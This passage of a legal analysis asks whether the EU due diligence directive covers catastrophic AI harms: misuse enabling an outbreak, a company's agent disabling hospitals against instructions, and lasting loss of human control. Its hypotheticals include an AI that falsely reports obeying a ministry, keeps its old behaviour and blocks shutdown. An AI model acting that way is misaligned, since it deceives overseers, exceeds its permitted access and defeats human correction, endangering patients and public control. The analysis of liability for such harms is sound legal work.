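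| C: lasting loss of control | Only once lives are at risk, and only if the company's own system creates the danger | Only once lives are at risk, and if the company's contribution is clear enough | Active route yes, passive route mostly no |

#### Scenario B

The patients' deaths are plainly an impact on persons, and they arise from the company's own operations. What remains is to show an abuse.

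On the narrow reading, the company must have breached the right itself or through someone acting for it. The agent is not a person in law, but the annex includes the security guards because they do the company's work under its control, and the agent does too. There is also no other wrongdoer, so if the company did not abuse the patients' right to life, nobody did, even though its own software caused their deaths.

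The example of the guards still applies even though the agent disobeyed the company's instructions, because the example refers to a lack of instruction "or" control. A company that orders its guards not to shoot but never supervises them has given instructions but lacks control. Likewise, a developer lacks control if it tells an agent to leave outside systems alone, gives it internet access and does not watch what it does.

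On the broad reading, the main question is whether the company took enough care. A supervisor would ask what access the agent had, whether anyone was monitoring it and how quickly staff could stop it. The company might argue that it could not have foreseen deaths in a hospital, but the reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo* weakens that defence if the company never investigated what its agent might do.

On this reading, abuse means a lack of care, but even a careful company must look for adverse impacts, because Article 8 covers potential ones. The company has to ask, before anything happens, whether people could die if its control over the agent failed. If they could, there is a potential abuse to prevent, and the company's precautions are the measures that the directive requires. The company therefore cannot use those precautions, or the fact that it has committed no abuse, to argue that the directive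 never applied.

Some patients would survive with injuries. The Committee distinguishes deprivation of life from injury to bodily or mental integrity, so entry 1 fits these patients less well once the harm has occurred. Entry 3, on liberty and security, is a more natural basis for their claims, though the Committee accepts that the two rights can overlap.

Scenario B would be much harder if the agent had been working for a customer, in the customer's systems. The company would then have the same problem as in Scenario A.

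#### Scenario A

The deaths in the outbreak are certainly arbitrary, and the number of victims does not prevent the right to life from applying. The difficulty is that the killer is a customer acting freely and criminally.

The narrow reading excludes this case because the customer is not a guard or an agent of the company and does not work under its direction. The customer abuses the victims' right to life, but a business partner's abuse can count against a company under the directive only if it occurs in the chain of activities. A customer that is an organisation with a commercial contract may well be a "business partner" under Article 3(1)(f), but its use of the model is outside the chain. For services, Recital 26 also excludes all related activities of downstream partners. If access to a model is a service, even a reseller's conduct is outside the chain.

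On the broad reading, the supervisor would examine the company's conduct rather than the customer's. If the company could foresee that weak safeguards would help someone cause an outbreak, its lack of care may have contributed to the deaths.

The Strasbourg judgments give this argument only partial support. They confirm that a third party's crime does not always excuse someone who should have prevented the harm. But *Osman* requires a risk to identified individuals, and in Scenario A nobody could name the victims beforehand. The lack of named victims is less of a problem under *Cannavacciuolo*, where the applicants had little in common beyond living in polluted municipalities. However, the pollution was already around them, while a disease that may one day kill people does not yet exist when a developer releases a model.

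The company's position could be much closer to *Osman* if its monitoring flagged a customer who kept asking how to grow and spread a pathogen, and staff left the account open. The company would then know of a particular person who might be planning to kill, and could take the obvious measure of closing the account. A company that has published its model's weights can't cut off a user this way, so any abuse would have to lie in the decision to publish, and the comparison with uncontrolled guards becomes rather strained.

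The company's strongest objection is based on the directive's structure, which excludes customers' use from the chain of activities. If a supervisor can treat every harmful use as a result of careless design, the directive would cover that use through the company's own operations, and the exclusion would have very little effect.

A reasonable answer is that Article 1(1)(a) of the European Union's directive lists a company's own operations separately from those of its business partners, so limiting which partner activities are covered does not limit coverage of the company's own operations. The exclusion still has a practical effect, because the company does not have to investigate each customer's conduct as it must a supplier's. It has to examine only its own decisions about design, safeguards and release. This answer seems the better one for a developer that runs the model itself and can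 see it being misused. But a court could reject it for fear of turning the directive into a general law of product liability, and Scenario A would then fall outside the duty even on a broad reading of "abuse".

#### Scenario C

At first, people in Scenario C lose only their say over public decisions, which entry 1 does not protect. The Committee includes "a life with dignity" in the right to life, but it explains this mainly through conditions such as food, water, shelter, health care and electricity. Adding political control would be a considerable stretch. Other rights in the ICCPR may fit better, if the residual clause covers them.

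The right to life becomes relevant when a harm could cause deaths. If AI systems run the electricity grid, the water supply or the hospitals, and people can no longer correct them, a serious fault could kill many people before anyone restores control. Because the directive covers potential impacts, Entry 1 can apply before anyone has died, and to harms far short of extinction. But the company must be able to show how its systems could cause deaths, and a general worry about human control is not enough.

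The active route then resembles Scenario B. If a company's own system resists correction and endangers lives, the company has lost control of something that was working for it, and even the narrow reading may cover such a case.

The passive route is much weaker, because each developer's contribution is so small. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court found a violation even though the pollution came from many sources, but it held the state responsible, and the state had authority over the whole region and all the polluters. No AI developer has comparable authority over other developers or over the governments that buy their systems. On the broad reading, a company whose model runs most of a country's hospitals might still contribute enough to commit an abuse, but a company that supplies one of many interchangeable systems probably would not, even if all of them together put everyone's life at risk.

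## Testing the harms against the clause for unlisted rights

The right to life does not cover the early stage of Scenario C, in which people lose their say over public decisions but nobody's life is in danger. The ICCPR does protect political rights, but none of them is among the 16 listed rights. They can count only through the residual clause, Article 3(1)(c)(ii). In the current European Union text, the clause has four requirements:

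- The right is missing from the 16, but one of the listed instruments contains it.
- A company or other legal entity can abuse the right.
- The abuse "directly impairs" a legal interest that the listed instruments protect.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen the risk to the right, given its business, its chain of activities, its sector and the setting in which it operates.

A harm must meet all four conditions. The definition for listed rights does not include the last three, so an unlisted right is harder to rely on.

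### How the clause came about

The European Commission proposed the directive on 23 February 2022. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022) reproduces the proposal's definition of an adverse human rights impact, which covered only violations of the rights and prohibitions in the annex. Point 21 of the annex was the clause for unlisted rights.

The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council on 1 December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note for the meeting, gives their reasons. They wanted companies to understand their obligations easily, and they needed to justify holding companies to treaties that bind only states. They therefore limited the annex to treaties that every member state had ratified, and to duties that companies, as well as states, can observe. They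 kept the catch-all clause for unlisted rights because they regarded human rights as indivisible, but clarified it to give "maximum predictability for companies".

Lara Wolters, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, wrote a draft report that would have widened the definition of adverse impacts to include a third kind, impacts on "good governance". That might have covered Scenario C, depending on how the law defined good governance. The final directive leaves it out, although the original review clause, as it appears in the European Union's 2025 consolidated text, required the Commission to consider adding it later.

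Parliament voted on its position on 1 June 2023, and five rounds of negotiation with the Council followed. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the December 2023 compromise kept the "logic" of the annex, a list of specific rights and prohibitions. *Synopse zur Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D)* (Rothenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), a comparison from the law firm Gleiss Lutz, shows that the negotiators deleted point 21 of the Commission's proposal and put the residual clause in Article 3, with the conditions it has today.

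They had also removed many instruments from Section 2, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the conventions on genocide, torture, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and disability. This narrowed the residual clause too, because it covers only rights in the instruments that remain. The loss is small for Scenario C, since the Universal Declaration's right to take part in government is also in the ICCPR.

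### Why technology-related rights depend on the clause

During the negotiations, Privacy International and more than 75 other organisations criticised the draft for neglecting the technology sector. They wanted the list to include rights that technology often affects, such as freedom of expression. They also wanted the directive to make clear that its lists were not exhaustive and that Section 1 did not rank above Section 2. The legislators left freedom of expression out of the 16 rights but included the closely related rights to privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of assembly.

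Freedom of expression is more likely to be missing from the list because the drafters had factories, farms and mines in mind than because companies need legal certainty, which is the usual explanation. A company that faces fines should be able to find out in advance what it must look for, and this is easier with a list than with the whole of human rights law. That is a good argument for having a list, but it doesn't explain why this right isn't on it. Every member state has ratified the ICCPR, and a company can interfere with expression, for instance by dismissing a worker over a political post. Leaving the right to a clause with several untested conditions also makes the law less predictable for companies.

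The same organisations asked the legislators to cover the misuse of a company's products by others, which would have helped with Scenario A. Either before this request or soon after it, the Council of the European Union adopted its 2022 position, which instead left out the use of products and services entirely.

### What each requirement excludes

#### A right in a listed instrument

The two UN Covenants date from 1966, and neither contains a right to human control over machines or to the survival of humanity. A lawyer therefore has to describe an AI harm as a violation of an existing right.

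It may also be unclear whether a right is missing from the list. Section 1 protects health for children and equality in employment, so a company could argue that the legislators chose to protect only those parts of the two rights. But Recital 32, in the Council of the EU's text, describes the clause as a way "to ensure comprehensive coverage of human rights", which it could hardly do if listing one part of a right excluded the rest.

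#### A right that a company can abuse

This condition excludes rights that only a state can infringe, such as the right to a fair criminal trial. It seems to test the right in general, so it should be enough that a company could abuse the right. Whether the company in question has abused it, or might, is a separate matter. Recital 37 refers companies to UN guidance on how their activities can affect human rights, and a supervisor would probably look there for examples.

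#### A direct impairment

The word "directly" is the hardest part of the clause to interpret. It could refer to causes, in which case an impairment is indirect if someone else's free decision comes between the abuse and the injury. Or it could refer to victims, in which case the clause covers people whose own rights are impaired but not others who lose out as a result.

A draft recital in the Council of the European Union's 2022 text somewhat supports the reading about victims. In its example, an employee who was hurt because the employer broke safety standards then can't pay the rent. The landlord has no claim against the employer, because the landlord's loss is only derivative. But the recital explained the rule on compensation, not the definition of an adverse impact, so it is weak evidence of what "directly" means here.

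As worded, the clause requires the abuse to impair the interest directly, but does not require the company that owes the duty to be close to the victim. If a supplier beats up a journalist, the impairment is direct even though the buyer is on another continent. This reading helps less when the alleged abuse is the company's own carelessness, because another person may then have to act before anyone is hurt. A court could reasonably require both direct impairment and a company close to the victim, so an argument that depends on only one of them is risky.

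#### A foreseeable risk

Article 3 requires that the company could have foreseen that the right "may be affected". Recital 32 is stricter, referring to foreseeing the risk of an "abuse", but the article prevails. The company therefore need not have foreseen that anyone would commit a legal wrong, or the exact course of events. Because the test is what the company could have foreseen, a company cannot rely on never having looked for the risk.

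The relevant circumstances include the company's sector and location. These factors suit supply chains best, since a company that buys minerals from a war zone should expect more trouble than one that buys furniture at home. For an AI developer, the sector will probably matter most. The condition excludes dangers that nobody in the industry could reasonably have anticipated. But leading developers have already promised to look for loss of control, so the condition should seldom be the main obstacle here.

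### The unlisted rights that matter for advanced AI

Five unlisted rights are worth testing. The table assumes that the company could have foreseen the risk.

| Right | Can a company abuse it? | Would the impairment be direct? |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation (ICCPR 25) | Yes | In Scenario C, yes if the company's own system defeats public decisions, probably not if people merely come to rely on AI |
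| Freedom of expression (ICCPR 19) | Yes | Yes, if the company's own system censors people or interferes with their opinions |
| Equality before the law (ICCPR 26) | Doubtful, except for discrimination | Yes, if the company itself discriminates |
| Adults' health (ICESCR 12) | Yes | Yes in Scenario B, doubtful in Scenario A |
| Self-determination (Article 1 of both Covenants) | Doubtful outside land and resources | Same as for political participation |

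Freedom of expression is clearly a right that a company can abuse, so it passes that test. Article 19 also protects the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek and receive information. In Scenario C, these rights would matter if AI systems controlled what people could read or say about those systems. If a developer's own service secretly suppressed criticism of it, the impairment would be direct. But Article 19 does not cover the loss of control itself, because people may be free to complain about a system they cannot change.

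Article 19 also does not prevent a developer from taking precautions against Scenario A. A developer whose model will not explain how to spread a pathogen is withholding information, but Article 19 allows states to restrict expression by law where this is necessary to protect public health or national security. Withholding the information for the same reason is therefore unlikely to be an abuse.

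Equality before the law adds the least. Article 26 is mainly about what laws contain and how courts and officials apply them, and companies neither make nor apply laws. It also requires the law to prohibit discrimination, which companies can practise, for instance in lending or housing. But an outbreak or a lasting loss of control harms people whatever group they belong to. Article 26 would be relevant only if the AI systems in Scenario C treated some groups worse than others, and even then it would cover the discrimination, not the loss of control.

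### Scenario C and political participation

Article 25 of the ICCPR gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. It also gives citizens the right to vote and stand in genuine elections and to have equal access to public service. States have the duty to secure these rights, but a company can still abuse them. An employer might threaten to dismiss workers who vote for a party it opposes, or a manufacturer might knowingly supply voting machines that miscount.

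#### Have people lost the right?

In Scenario C, elections may continue as before. The company could argue that Article 25 entitles citizens to choose a government but does not guarantee that the government can do what it wants. Democracies often limit their own freedom of action, for example through independent central banks, treaties and contracts that last for decades. An AI system that runs the electricity grid and that ministers cannot easily alter might seem to be another such limit.

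A parliament can usually repeal a central bank's statute or leave a treaty, even if the consequences are serious, but in Scenario C nobody can reverse the decision. If elected representatives permanently lose control over an important area of public life, citizens can still vote but can no longer influence that area, and their right to take part in public affairs loses much of its substance.

This argument applies only if the loss of control is both broad and lasting. A faulty benefits system that takes two years to replace is bad administration, but calling it a loss of political rights would be an exaggeration. Article 25 has no threshold separating the two, so a court would have to set one.

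#### When the system resists

Suppose a developer runs a system for a ministry on the developer's own computers. The government orders a change in how the system allocates electricity. The system reports that it has made the change, but it keeps allocating electricity as before and prevents staff from shutting it down.

This is the best case for applying the clause. The system defeats a decision of elected representatives, and the result doesn't depend on anyone else's free choice. The citizens differ from the landlord because the right to take part in public affairs is their own. The harm also arises from the company's own operations, since the developer's staff designed, tested and supervised the system. If careless control of an agent can be an abuse of the right to life, it seems that it can also be an abuse of the right in Article 25.

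The company would have a better defence if the ministry ran the system on its own computers. The system would then be operating on the ministry's behalf, and the company's part would have ended with design and delivery.

#### When the system obeys but nobody can correct it

A company might instead build a system that never violates its instructions but that nobody outside the company understands well enough to correct or replace. A ministry could install the system, dismiss the staff who did the work, and find years later that it can't operate without it.

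Building such a system is probably not an abuse in itself. The ministry chose to install it and give up the alternative, and Article 25 binds the state, not the developer. If "directly" refers to causes, the ministry's decision makes the impairment indirect. If it refers to victims, the impairment may be direct, but the supervisor must still explain why an ordinary sale to a willing customer was an abuse.

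The answer could change if the company hid the problem. If a manufacturer hides from officials that they cannot audit its voting machines, they cannot make an informed choice, so their decision to buy the machines excuses the manufacturer much less. The same should be true of a developer that knows its system resists correction but tells the ministry otherwise.

The clause almost certainly does not cover the passive route to loss of control. The case for coverage is weaker still here, because no company has blocked a public decision or misled anyone. A developer can foresee this route in general terms, but the harm results from many free decisions by other people.

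#### When the system sways voters

AI systems could also shape public decisions by influencing the people who make them. Article 25 requires elections that guarantee the free expression of the voters' will. A company that used its own chatbot to secretly manipulate users before an election would directly interfere with that right. A company that carelessly let its chatbot do this without being instructed to would arguably also interfere with it directly. If a customer sets up the manipulation, the developer has the same defence as in Scenario A.

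#### What a company would have to do

Because the directive covers potential impacts, the developer of the ministry's system would have to check, before the system defied a government, whether the ministry could still override it, switch it off and continue the service by other means. If not, the developer would have to take appropriate measures, such as testing the shutdown procedure or helping the ministry keep a manual alternative. These demands are modest, which might make a supervisor more willing to accept a fairly novel reading of Article 25.

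### Self-determination

Article 1, which is the same in both Covenants, describes the loss in Scenario C better than Article 25 does. Under it, all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status" and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. A population that cannot correct the systems that govern it has arguably lost this freedom, even if it still holds elections. Article 1 also covers a loss that a whole people suffers together, so there is no need to identify what each citizen has lost.

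Self-determination is weaker as a legal argument, however. The annex refers to Article 1 only in entry 16, on land, resources and means of subsistence. A company could argue that the legislators considered Article 1 and included only the part that companies can abuse, by seizing land or resources. The article's political part is mainly about colonial rule and foreign domination, which are things that states do.

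The right to self-determination also belongs to peoples, while Article 3 requires an impact on "persons". This difference is less of a problem because entry 16 protects "individuals, groupings and communities" and because a people consists of persons. But a supervisor would have to decide which people had lost its self-determination, and a system that operates across 30 countries does not affect one people in particular.

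A lawyer would therefore do better to rely on Article 25 and cite Article 1 in support, to show that the Covenants protect a population's control over its own future as well as the procedure for electing a government. Article 25 protects only citizens, so Article 1 could be more useful for people who are not citizens of the state that governs them. If a company's system took lasting control of a territory whose inhabitants had no vote, Article 1 might be the only one of the two that applied.

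### Scenarios A and B and the right to health

Article 12 of the ICESCR protects everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. Entries 8 and 15 of the annex already protect parts of this right, which implies that companies can abuse it. In Scenarios A and B, the residual clause could extend the protection to adults who fall ill or go without treatment but survive.

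This adds little in Scenario A. Article 12 expressly mentions the prevention and control of epidemics, so an outbreak falls within its subject matter. But the customer's crime comes between the company's weak safeguards and the illness, so the impairment may be indirect. The right to life does not require direct impairment. The directive might therefore cover an adult who dies in the outbreak but not one who survives with permanent lung damage, unless the right to security applies. In practice, a company that takes appropriate measures to prevent the deaths will also prevent most of the other injuries.

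The clause is more useful in Scenario B. Article 12 also requires states to create conditions that assure medical care for everyone who is sick, and an agent that disables a hospital takes that care away. The patients lose something that the Covenant protects as their own right, while the landlord lost only rent. The comparison would therefore fail if the company argued that the hospital is the direct victim and the patients are in the same position as the landlord. No one else's free decision comes between the attack and the loss of treatment.

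A hospital attack could therefore be an adverse impact even if everyone survives, for instance if staff manage to move intensive care patients but have to cancel hundreds of operations. The company must still have been able to foresee a risk to people's health. That is easier to establish than a foreseeable risk of death, because a developer that knows its agent might break into outside networks can expect some of them to belong to hospitals.

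## Testing the harms against the environmental entries

An adult who survives the outbreak in Scenario A with permanent lung damage may have no protection under the right to life or the residual clause. Entry 15 of the listed rights could fill that gap, because it prohibits environmental degradation that harms "a person's health" and has none of the residual clause's extra conditions. Item 1 of Part II, on biological diversity, could also apply. It refers to a treaty on genetically modified organisms, and that treaty counts viruses as organisms.

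### Entry 15: environmental degradation

Under the wording of entry 15 in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), somebody must first cause "measurable environmental degradation". The examples are harmful soil change, water or air pollution, harmful emissions, excessive water consumption, degradation of land, and other impacts on natural resources, such as deforestation. The degradation must then have at least one of five effects:

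- (a) it substantially impairs the natural basis for producing food
- (b) it denies a person safe and clean drinking water
- (c) it destroys sanitary facilities or makes them difficult to use
- (d) it harms a person's health, safety, normal use of land or lawful possessions
- (e) it substantially harms ecosystem services, meaning the ways in which nature contributes to human wellbeing

*New Wine in Old Bottles* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by Virginie Rouas, Julia Otten and Daniel Torán, traces some of the language in (a) to (d) to Germany's supply chain act. Rouas, Otten and Torán regard (e) as broader because human wellbeing includes more than any particular human right.

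"Measurable" applies to the degradation in all five cases. It could set a low threshold that any change instruments can detect would meet. It could also exclude damage that scientists have good reason to expect but cannot yet quantify. "Substantially" applies only to food production and ecosystem services, and the entry does not indicate how much damage is substantial. Van den Berghe and colleagues call both words ambiguous and recommend that member states remove or clarify them in their national laws.

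In Scenario A, the word "substantially" matters little, because effect (d) does not include it and one sick person is enough. The word "measurable" is harder to apply, because a company has to look for potential impacts and there is nothing to measure before an attack. The sensible test is whether the degradation would be measurable if it happened.

Entry 15's list of examples of environmental degradation is open, and some pathogen attacks are easy to regard as pollution. If the customer puts a pathogen into a reservoir, the entry fits well, because the water becomes unsafe to drink, laboratories can measure the contamination, and people fall ill.

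Entry 15 fits badly if the disease spreads from person to person. The air carries the pathogen briefly but is no worse afterwards, and most victims catch the disease from other people. The words "or other impact on natural resources" suggest that the examples before them are impacts on natural resources too. A court would therefore probably require damage to soil, water, air or living nature, and illness caused by that damage. A lawyer could reply that the first victims breathed polluted air, and that later infections also count because entry 15 does not require a direct injury. This reading is possible, but it would treat almost any carelessly transmitted infection as environmental degradation.

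### Item 1 of Part II: biological diversity

Item 1 is an obligation to "avoid or minimise adverse impacts on biological diversity". Courts must interpret it in line with Article 10(b) of the Convention on Biological Diversity and the applicable national law. The item also includes the obligations of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty under that convention, on "the development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release of living modified organisms".

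Item 1 is wider than the article it refers to. Article 10(b) of the Convention on Biological Diversity requires states to adopt measures "relating to the use of biological resources". The Commission's proposal for the directive kept that limit, but the final text drops it. Finn Robin Schufft, Ceren Yildiz and Anna Aseeva infer in *Towards Planetary Boundaries for Business?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the legislators widened the obligation deliberately and in effect created a new rule. An AI company uses no biological resources when it trains or sells a model, so item 1 could apply to that business only if their inference is right. The company could argue that courts must still interpret the item in line with Article 10(b), which would restore the limit.

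#### Is the pathogen a living modified organism?

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) was adopted by states in Montreal in January 2000. Article 3 defines a living modified organism as a living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, and it expressly counts viruses as living organisms. Modern biotechnology means laboratory techniques that work on DNA and other nucleic acids, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. The techniques must overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and traditional breeding and selection do not count.

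A genetically engineered virus meets this definition, but a natural pathogen that the customer grows does not. An exact laboratory copy of an existing virus probably doesn't either, because its genetic combination is not new, even though the technique is modern. Whether the Protocol applies would therefore depend on how the customer made the weapon, which has little to do with how dangerous it is or how careful the AI company was. Treaties on biological weapons deal with such attacks more directly, but the annex lists none of them.

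The Protocol's exclusions are narrow. Article 5 excludes only the movement between countries of certain pharmaceuticals for humans, so it does not exclude weapons. Article 6 exempts organisms in transit and those destined for "contained use", for instance in a closed laboratory, but only from the procedure by which an importing country must agree in advance. The general duty in Article 2(2) still applies, so states must ensure that people develop, handle and release modified organisms in a way that prevents or reduces the risks. Although the Protocol focuses on movement between countries, this duty can also cover a release within one country.

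#### Does the item protect human health?

Article 4 is a more serious obstacle. It limits the Protocol to organisms that may harm biodiversity or its sustainable use, "taking also into account risks to human health". Articles 1 and 2(2) use the same phrase, which most naturally means that health is an additional consideration once an organism threatens biodiversity. The Secretariat's introduction supports a broader reading because it describes biosafety as protecting both human health and the environment, but it is not part of the treaty.

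Even on the generous reading of the Protocol, the directive would not cover a disease that affects only humans. Item 1 concerns adverse impacts on biological diversity, and Part II of the annex counts only under Article 3(1)(b), which requires an adverse impact on the environment. A modified virus that infects only people has no such impact. The Protocol also mentions human health separately, which would be unnecessary if every harm to humans were already a harm to biodiversity. This counts against the argument that the directive covers such a virus because humans are part of biological diversity.

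If the virus also killed wild birds, item 1 could apply, and the danger to people would then be relevant to which precautions were appropriate. But it would be odd for a company's duty to prevent an epidemic to depend on whether the virus also killed birds.

The table applies both entries to three versions of the attack, leaving aside who is responsible for it.

| Attack | Entry 15 | Item 1 of Part II |
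|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus that spreads only among people | Probably not, because it degrades no natural resource | No, because it does not harm biodiversity |
| Engineered virus that also kills wild animals | Perhaps, if losing the animals substantially harms ecosystem services | Yes |
| Natural pathogen in a reservoir | Yes, as water pollution | Only if wildlife suffers, and then without the Protocol |

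### The AI company's part in the attack

Entry 15 prohibits "causing" degradation, and the customer, not the company, poisons the reservoir. Entry 1 gives the example of a company that fails to control its guards, but Entry 15 has no similar example, so there is less support for including a company whose carelessness helped somebody else do the damage.

The Protocol is a worse fit. Its obligations concern people who work with organisms, which AI companies normally don't do. A company that publishes a model's weights releases software, not a virus. The word "development" comes closest to covering an AI company, because its model might help design an organism, but the customer still develops it.

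The Protocol could be more relevant to an AI company's own safety research. Suppose the company pays a laboratory to test whether its model helps people carry out experiments on modified viruses. The laboratory handles modified organisms, and it is probably an upstream business partner in the chain of activities because its work contributes to the development of the company's product. If a virus could escape and harm wildlife, the company would have to consider that risk, but such an escape would be a laboratory accident, not Scenario A.

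Whether the directive covers the customer's attack again depends on whether the company's design and release decisions count as its own operations. Daniel Schönfelder and Michaela Streibelt defend treating them this way in Verfassungsblog's *Only Half Thrown Under the Bus* (2025). They argue that the directive limits the chain of activities to protect companies from harms over which they lack reasonable leverage. In their view, this reason does not apply to the design and distribution of a company's own products, which it fully controls, even if the harm occurs downstream. Their examples are agrochemicals with incorrect safety information on the label and pesticides that cause disease when people use them.

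A pesticide of that kind does harm in its intended use. Schönfelder and Streibelt write of "inherently harmful products", and a general-purpose AI model that a criminal misuses is not obviously one of them. The argument would be stronger for a model that a company built specifically to design viruses and sold without checking who was buying it.

ClientEarth's *Corporate Environmental Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (2024), by contrast, says the directive misses harm from the use and disposal of products. Its example is PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, and it cites an estimate of EUR 52–84 billion a year for some of the health-related costs of exposure across Europe. If supervisors accepted Schönfelder and Streibelt's argument, the directive would cover much of this harm, so chemical companies have as much reason as AI companies to oppose it.

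### Scenarios B and C

Neither of the other scenarios has much to do with these entries. An agent that disables hospital computers does not degrade soil, water or air. If it broke into a sewage works and untreated waste flowed into a river, entry 15 could apply, and the company could not blame a customer. Scenario C has no environmental effect in its early stage. Later, entry 15 would be relevant only if systems that people could not correct caused pollution or similar damage. AI developers are more likely to encounter entry 15 through the water and energy their data centres use.

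### The precedent of climate change

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is another large-scale danger without its own entry in the annex. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed adding the Paris Agreement, the main treaty on limiting global warming, to the annex. The Council preferred to keep climate separate from environmental due diligence. Verfassungsblog's *From Paper to Practice* (2024), also by Rouas, Otten and Torán, reports that the legislators left the treaty out and gave climate its own article.

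That article, Article 22, required companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan. They had to use their best efforts to make their business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The plan had to include targets for 2030 and for every five years up to 2050.

A separate article had the considerable advantage of covering emissions from customers' use of a company's products. As ClientEarth explained in its 2024 guide, this was because the duty followed the categories of greenhouse gas accounting instead of the chain of activities. A separate article on AI could cover customers' misuse of models in the same way, which would remove the main obstacle in Scenario A.

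But Omnibus I deleted Article 22 less than two years after the directive's adoption and left the annex unchanged. Recital 47 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) calls the climate provisions disproportionate, particularly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and says they could create legal uncertainty. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) attributes the deletion to opposition from foreign governments and intensive lobbying by the fossil fuel industry.

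#### Does entry 15 still cover climate harm?

ClientEarth argues that "harmful emissions" in entry 15 must include greenhouse gases, because the entry mentions them separately from "water or air pollution". Human rights law also recognises climate change as a serious threat to the rights that the directive protects. Schönfelder and Streibelt reach the same conclusion. They think Omnibus I removed only the requirement to have a climate plan regardless of a company's other priorities, and that companies must still look for climate harm and rank it alongside other adverse impacts.

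The argument is plausible but far from secure. Noise and radiation are emissions, and neither is obviously water or air pollution, so "harmful emissions" can add something to those terms without covering greenhouse gases. A supervisor would also have to link one company's emissions to measurable degradation, much as it would have to isolate one developer's contribution in the passive route of Scenario C.

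The drafting history also gives little support for reading the environmental entries to cover climate harm. Schufft, Yildiz and Aseeva concluded in June 2024, when the directive still contained Article 22, that the legislators had "entirely excluded" climate from environmental due diligence. Frank Bold wrote of the political agreement, before the text was final, that the definition of environmental impacts "does not encompass climate liability". Even those who favour a broad reading want clearer wording. Van den Berghe and colleagues recommend that national laws state that environmental degradation includes climate-related impacts, and ClientEarth (2026) has asked the Commission to clarify the "real breadth" of the environmental entries in its guidelines.

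#### What this implies for AI

If ClientEarth is right, a danger can be covered without its own entry or treaty, as long as an existing entry describes the harm it does. Entry 15 lists "harmful emissions" but nothing as helpful for AI catastrophe, so entry 1 is the better basis, because the right to life applies whatever technology caused the death.

The argument that the general duty covers AI catastrophe is stronger in one respect than the argument that it covers climate harm. The legislators considered the Paris Agreement and left it out, then repealed the climate article, so a company can argue that they did not want the general duty to cover climate harm. They have made no comparable decision about AI catastrophe.

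A separate AI article could weaken that position. While it was in force, companies could argue that it alone covered the subject. If a later amendment repealed it, they could argue that the legislators had removed AI catastrophe from the directive altogether. An entry in the annex would avoid this problem, but customers' misuse would still be outside the chain of activities.

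## Whether harm to future generations counts

Scenario C could leave people born a century from now under systems nobody can correct, or result in nobody being born at all. Article 3(1)(c) of the directive defines an adverse human rights impact as an "impact on persons", but the directive does not define "persons". If the word means only people who are alive when a company acts, the definition excludes much of the harm that makes Scenario C so serious.

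### People alive now, people born later and people who never exist

People alive today count even if the harm reaches them late in life. A child born in July 2029, when companies' duties begin, could live past 2110. Most dangers that a company could realistically foresee therefore fall within the definition even if it covers only living people.

The best argument for counting harm to people born later is that a company must also prevent potential impacts, so the natural test is whether there would be an impact on persons when the harm occurred. Suppose a developer's system starts running a hospital network in 2030, and a fault in it kills a 20-year-old patient in 2060. Although she was born after the company acted, she is a person with a right to life when she dies. It would be odd to count her mother's death in the same ward but not hers.

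This argument does not require a court to hold that unborn people have rights today. Courts would be reluctant to do that, partly because of what it might imply about abortion.

Other parts of the directive are consistent with counting people born later. Article 3(1)(v) measures severity partly by the number of individuals who "are or may be affected" and by irreversibility. Recital 16, in the Council of the European Union's text, lists sustainable development among the directive's aims, which is usually defined to include the needs of future generations.

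The definition of remediation in Article 3(1)(t) fits future generations less well. It requires a company to restore people, as far as possible, to the situation they would have been in without the impact. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large events change which people meet and have children. Someone born after 50 years of Scenario C would probably not exist if those years had gone differently, so there is no other situation to restore them to. This complicates compensation, but the person can still have suffered an abuse, just as a child born into slavery has suffered one even if the child's parents would never have met in freedom.

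Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. That loss cannot count as an adverse impact under the directive, because people who never exist are not persons at any time.

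This question matters less in practice than it seems, because extinction would also kill more than eight billion living people, all of whom entry 1 protects. Future generations would matter mainly when a company ranks dangers by severity. If only the number of living people affected counted, a disaster that spared 1% of humanity would be almost as severe as extinction. But survivors might rebuild, and Article 3(1)(v) lets a company consider that difference when it assesses irreversibility.

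### The Maastricht Principles

*Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest statement of the view that people not yet born have rights now. A group of human rights experts adopted the principles in February 2023, arguing that human rights treaties protect all members of the human family and contain no time limit.

Several of the principles concern the dangers in the three scenarios. Under these principles, states violate the rights of future generations if they develop or use AI systems that threaten the full enjoyment of those rights, or if they develop biological weapons. Businesses must carry out human rights due diligence on behalf of future generations, and it must cover the businesses' products and services "in all their business relationships". That scope is much wider than the directive's chain of activities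 and would include customers. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to pursue a risky activity, and it grows with the scale and irreversibility of the threat.

Even this document does not protect people who will never exist. It defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and it states that it recognises no right of embryos or fetuses to be born.

The Maastricht Principles are not legally binding. Ararteko's *Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, from the Basque ombudsman's office, calls them a soft law instrument, and Maastricht University describes them as an expert opinion. The signatories include current and former members of UN treaty bodies, but they signed as experts, not on behalf of states. The principles also combine existing law with what the drafters call "progressive interpretation", and a reader cannot always tell the two apart.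 The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the legal sources separately, in about 250 pages.

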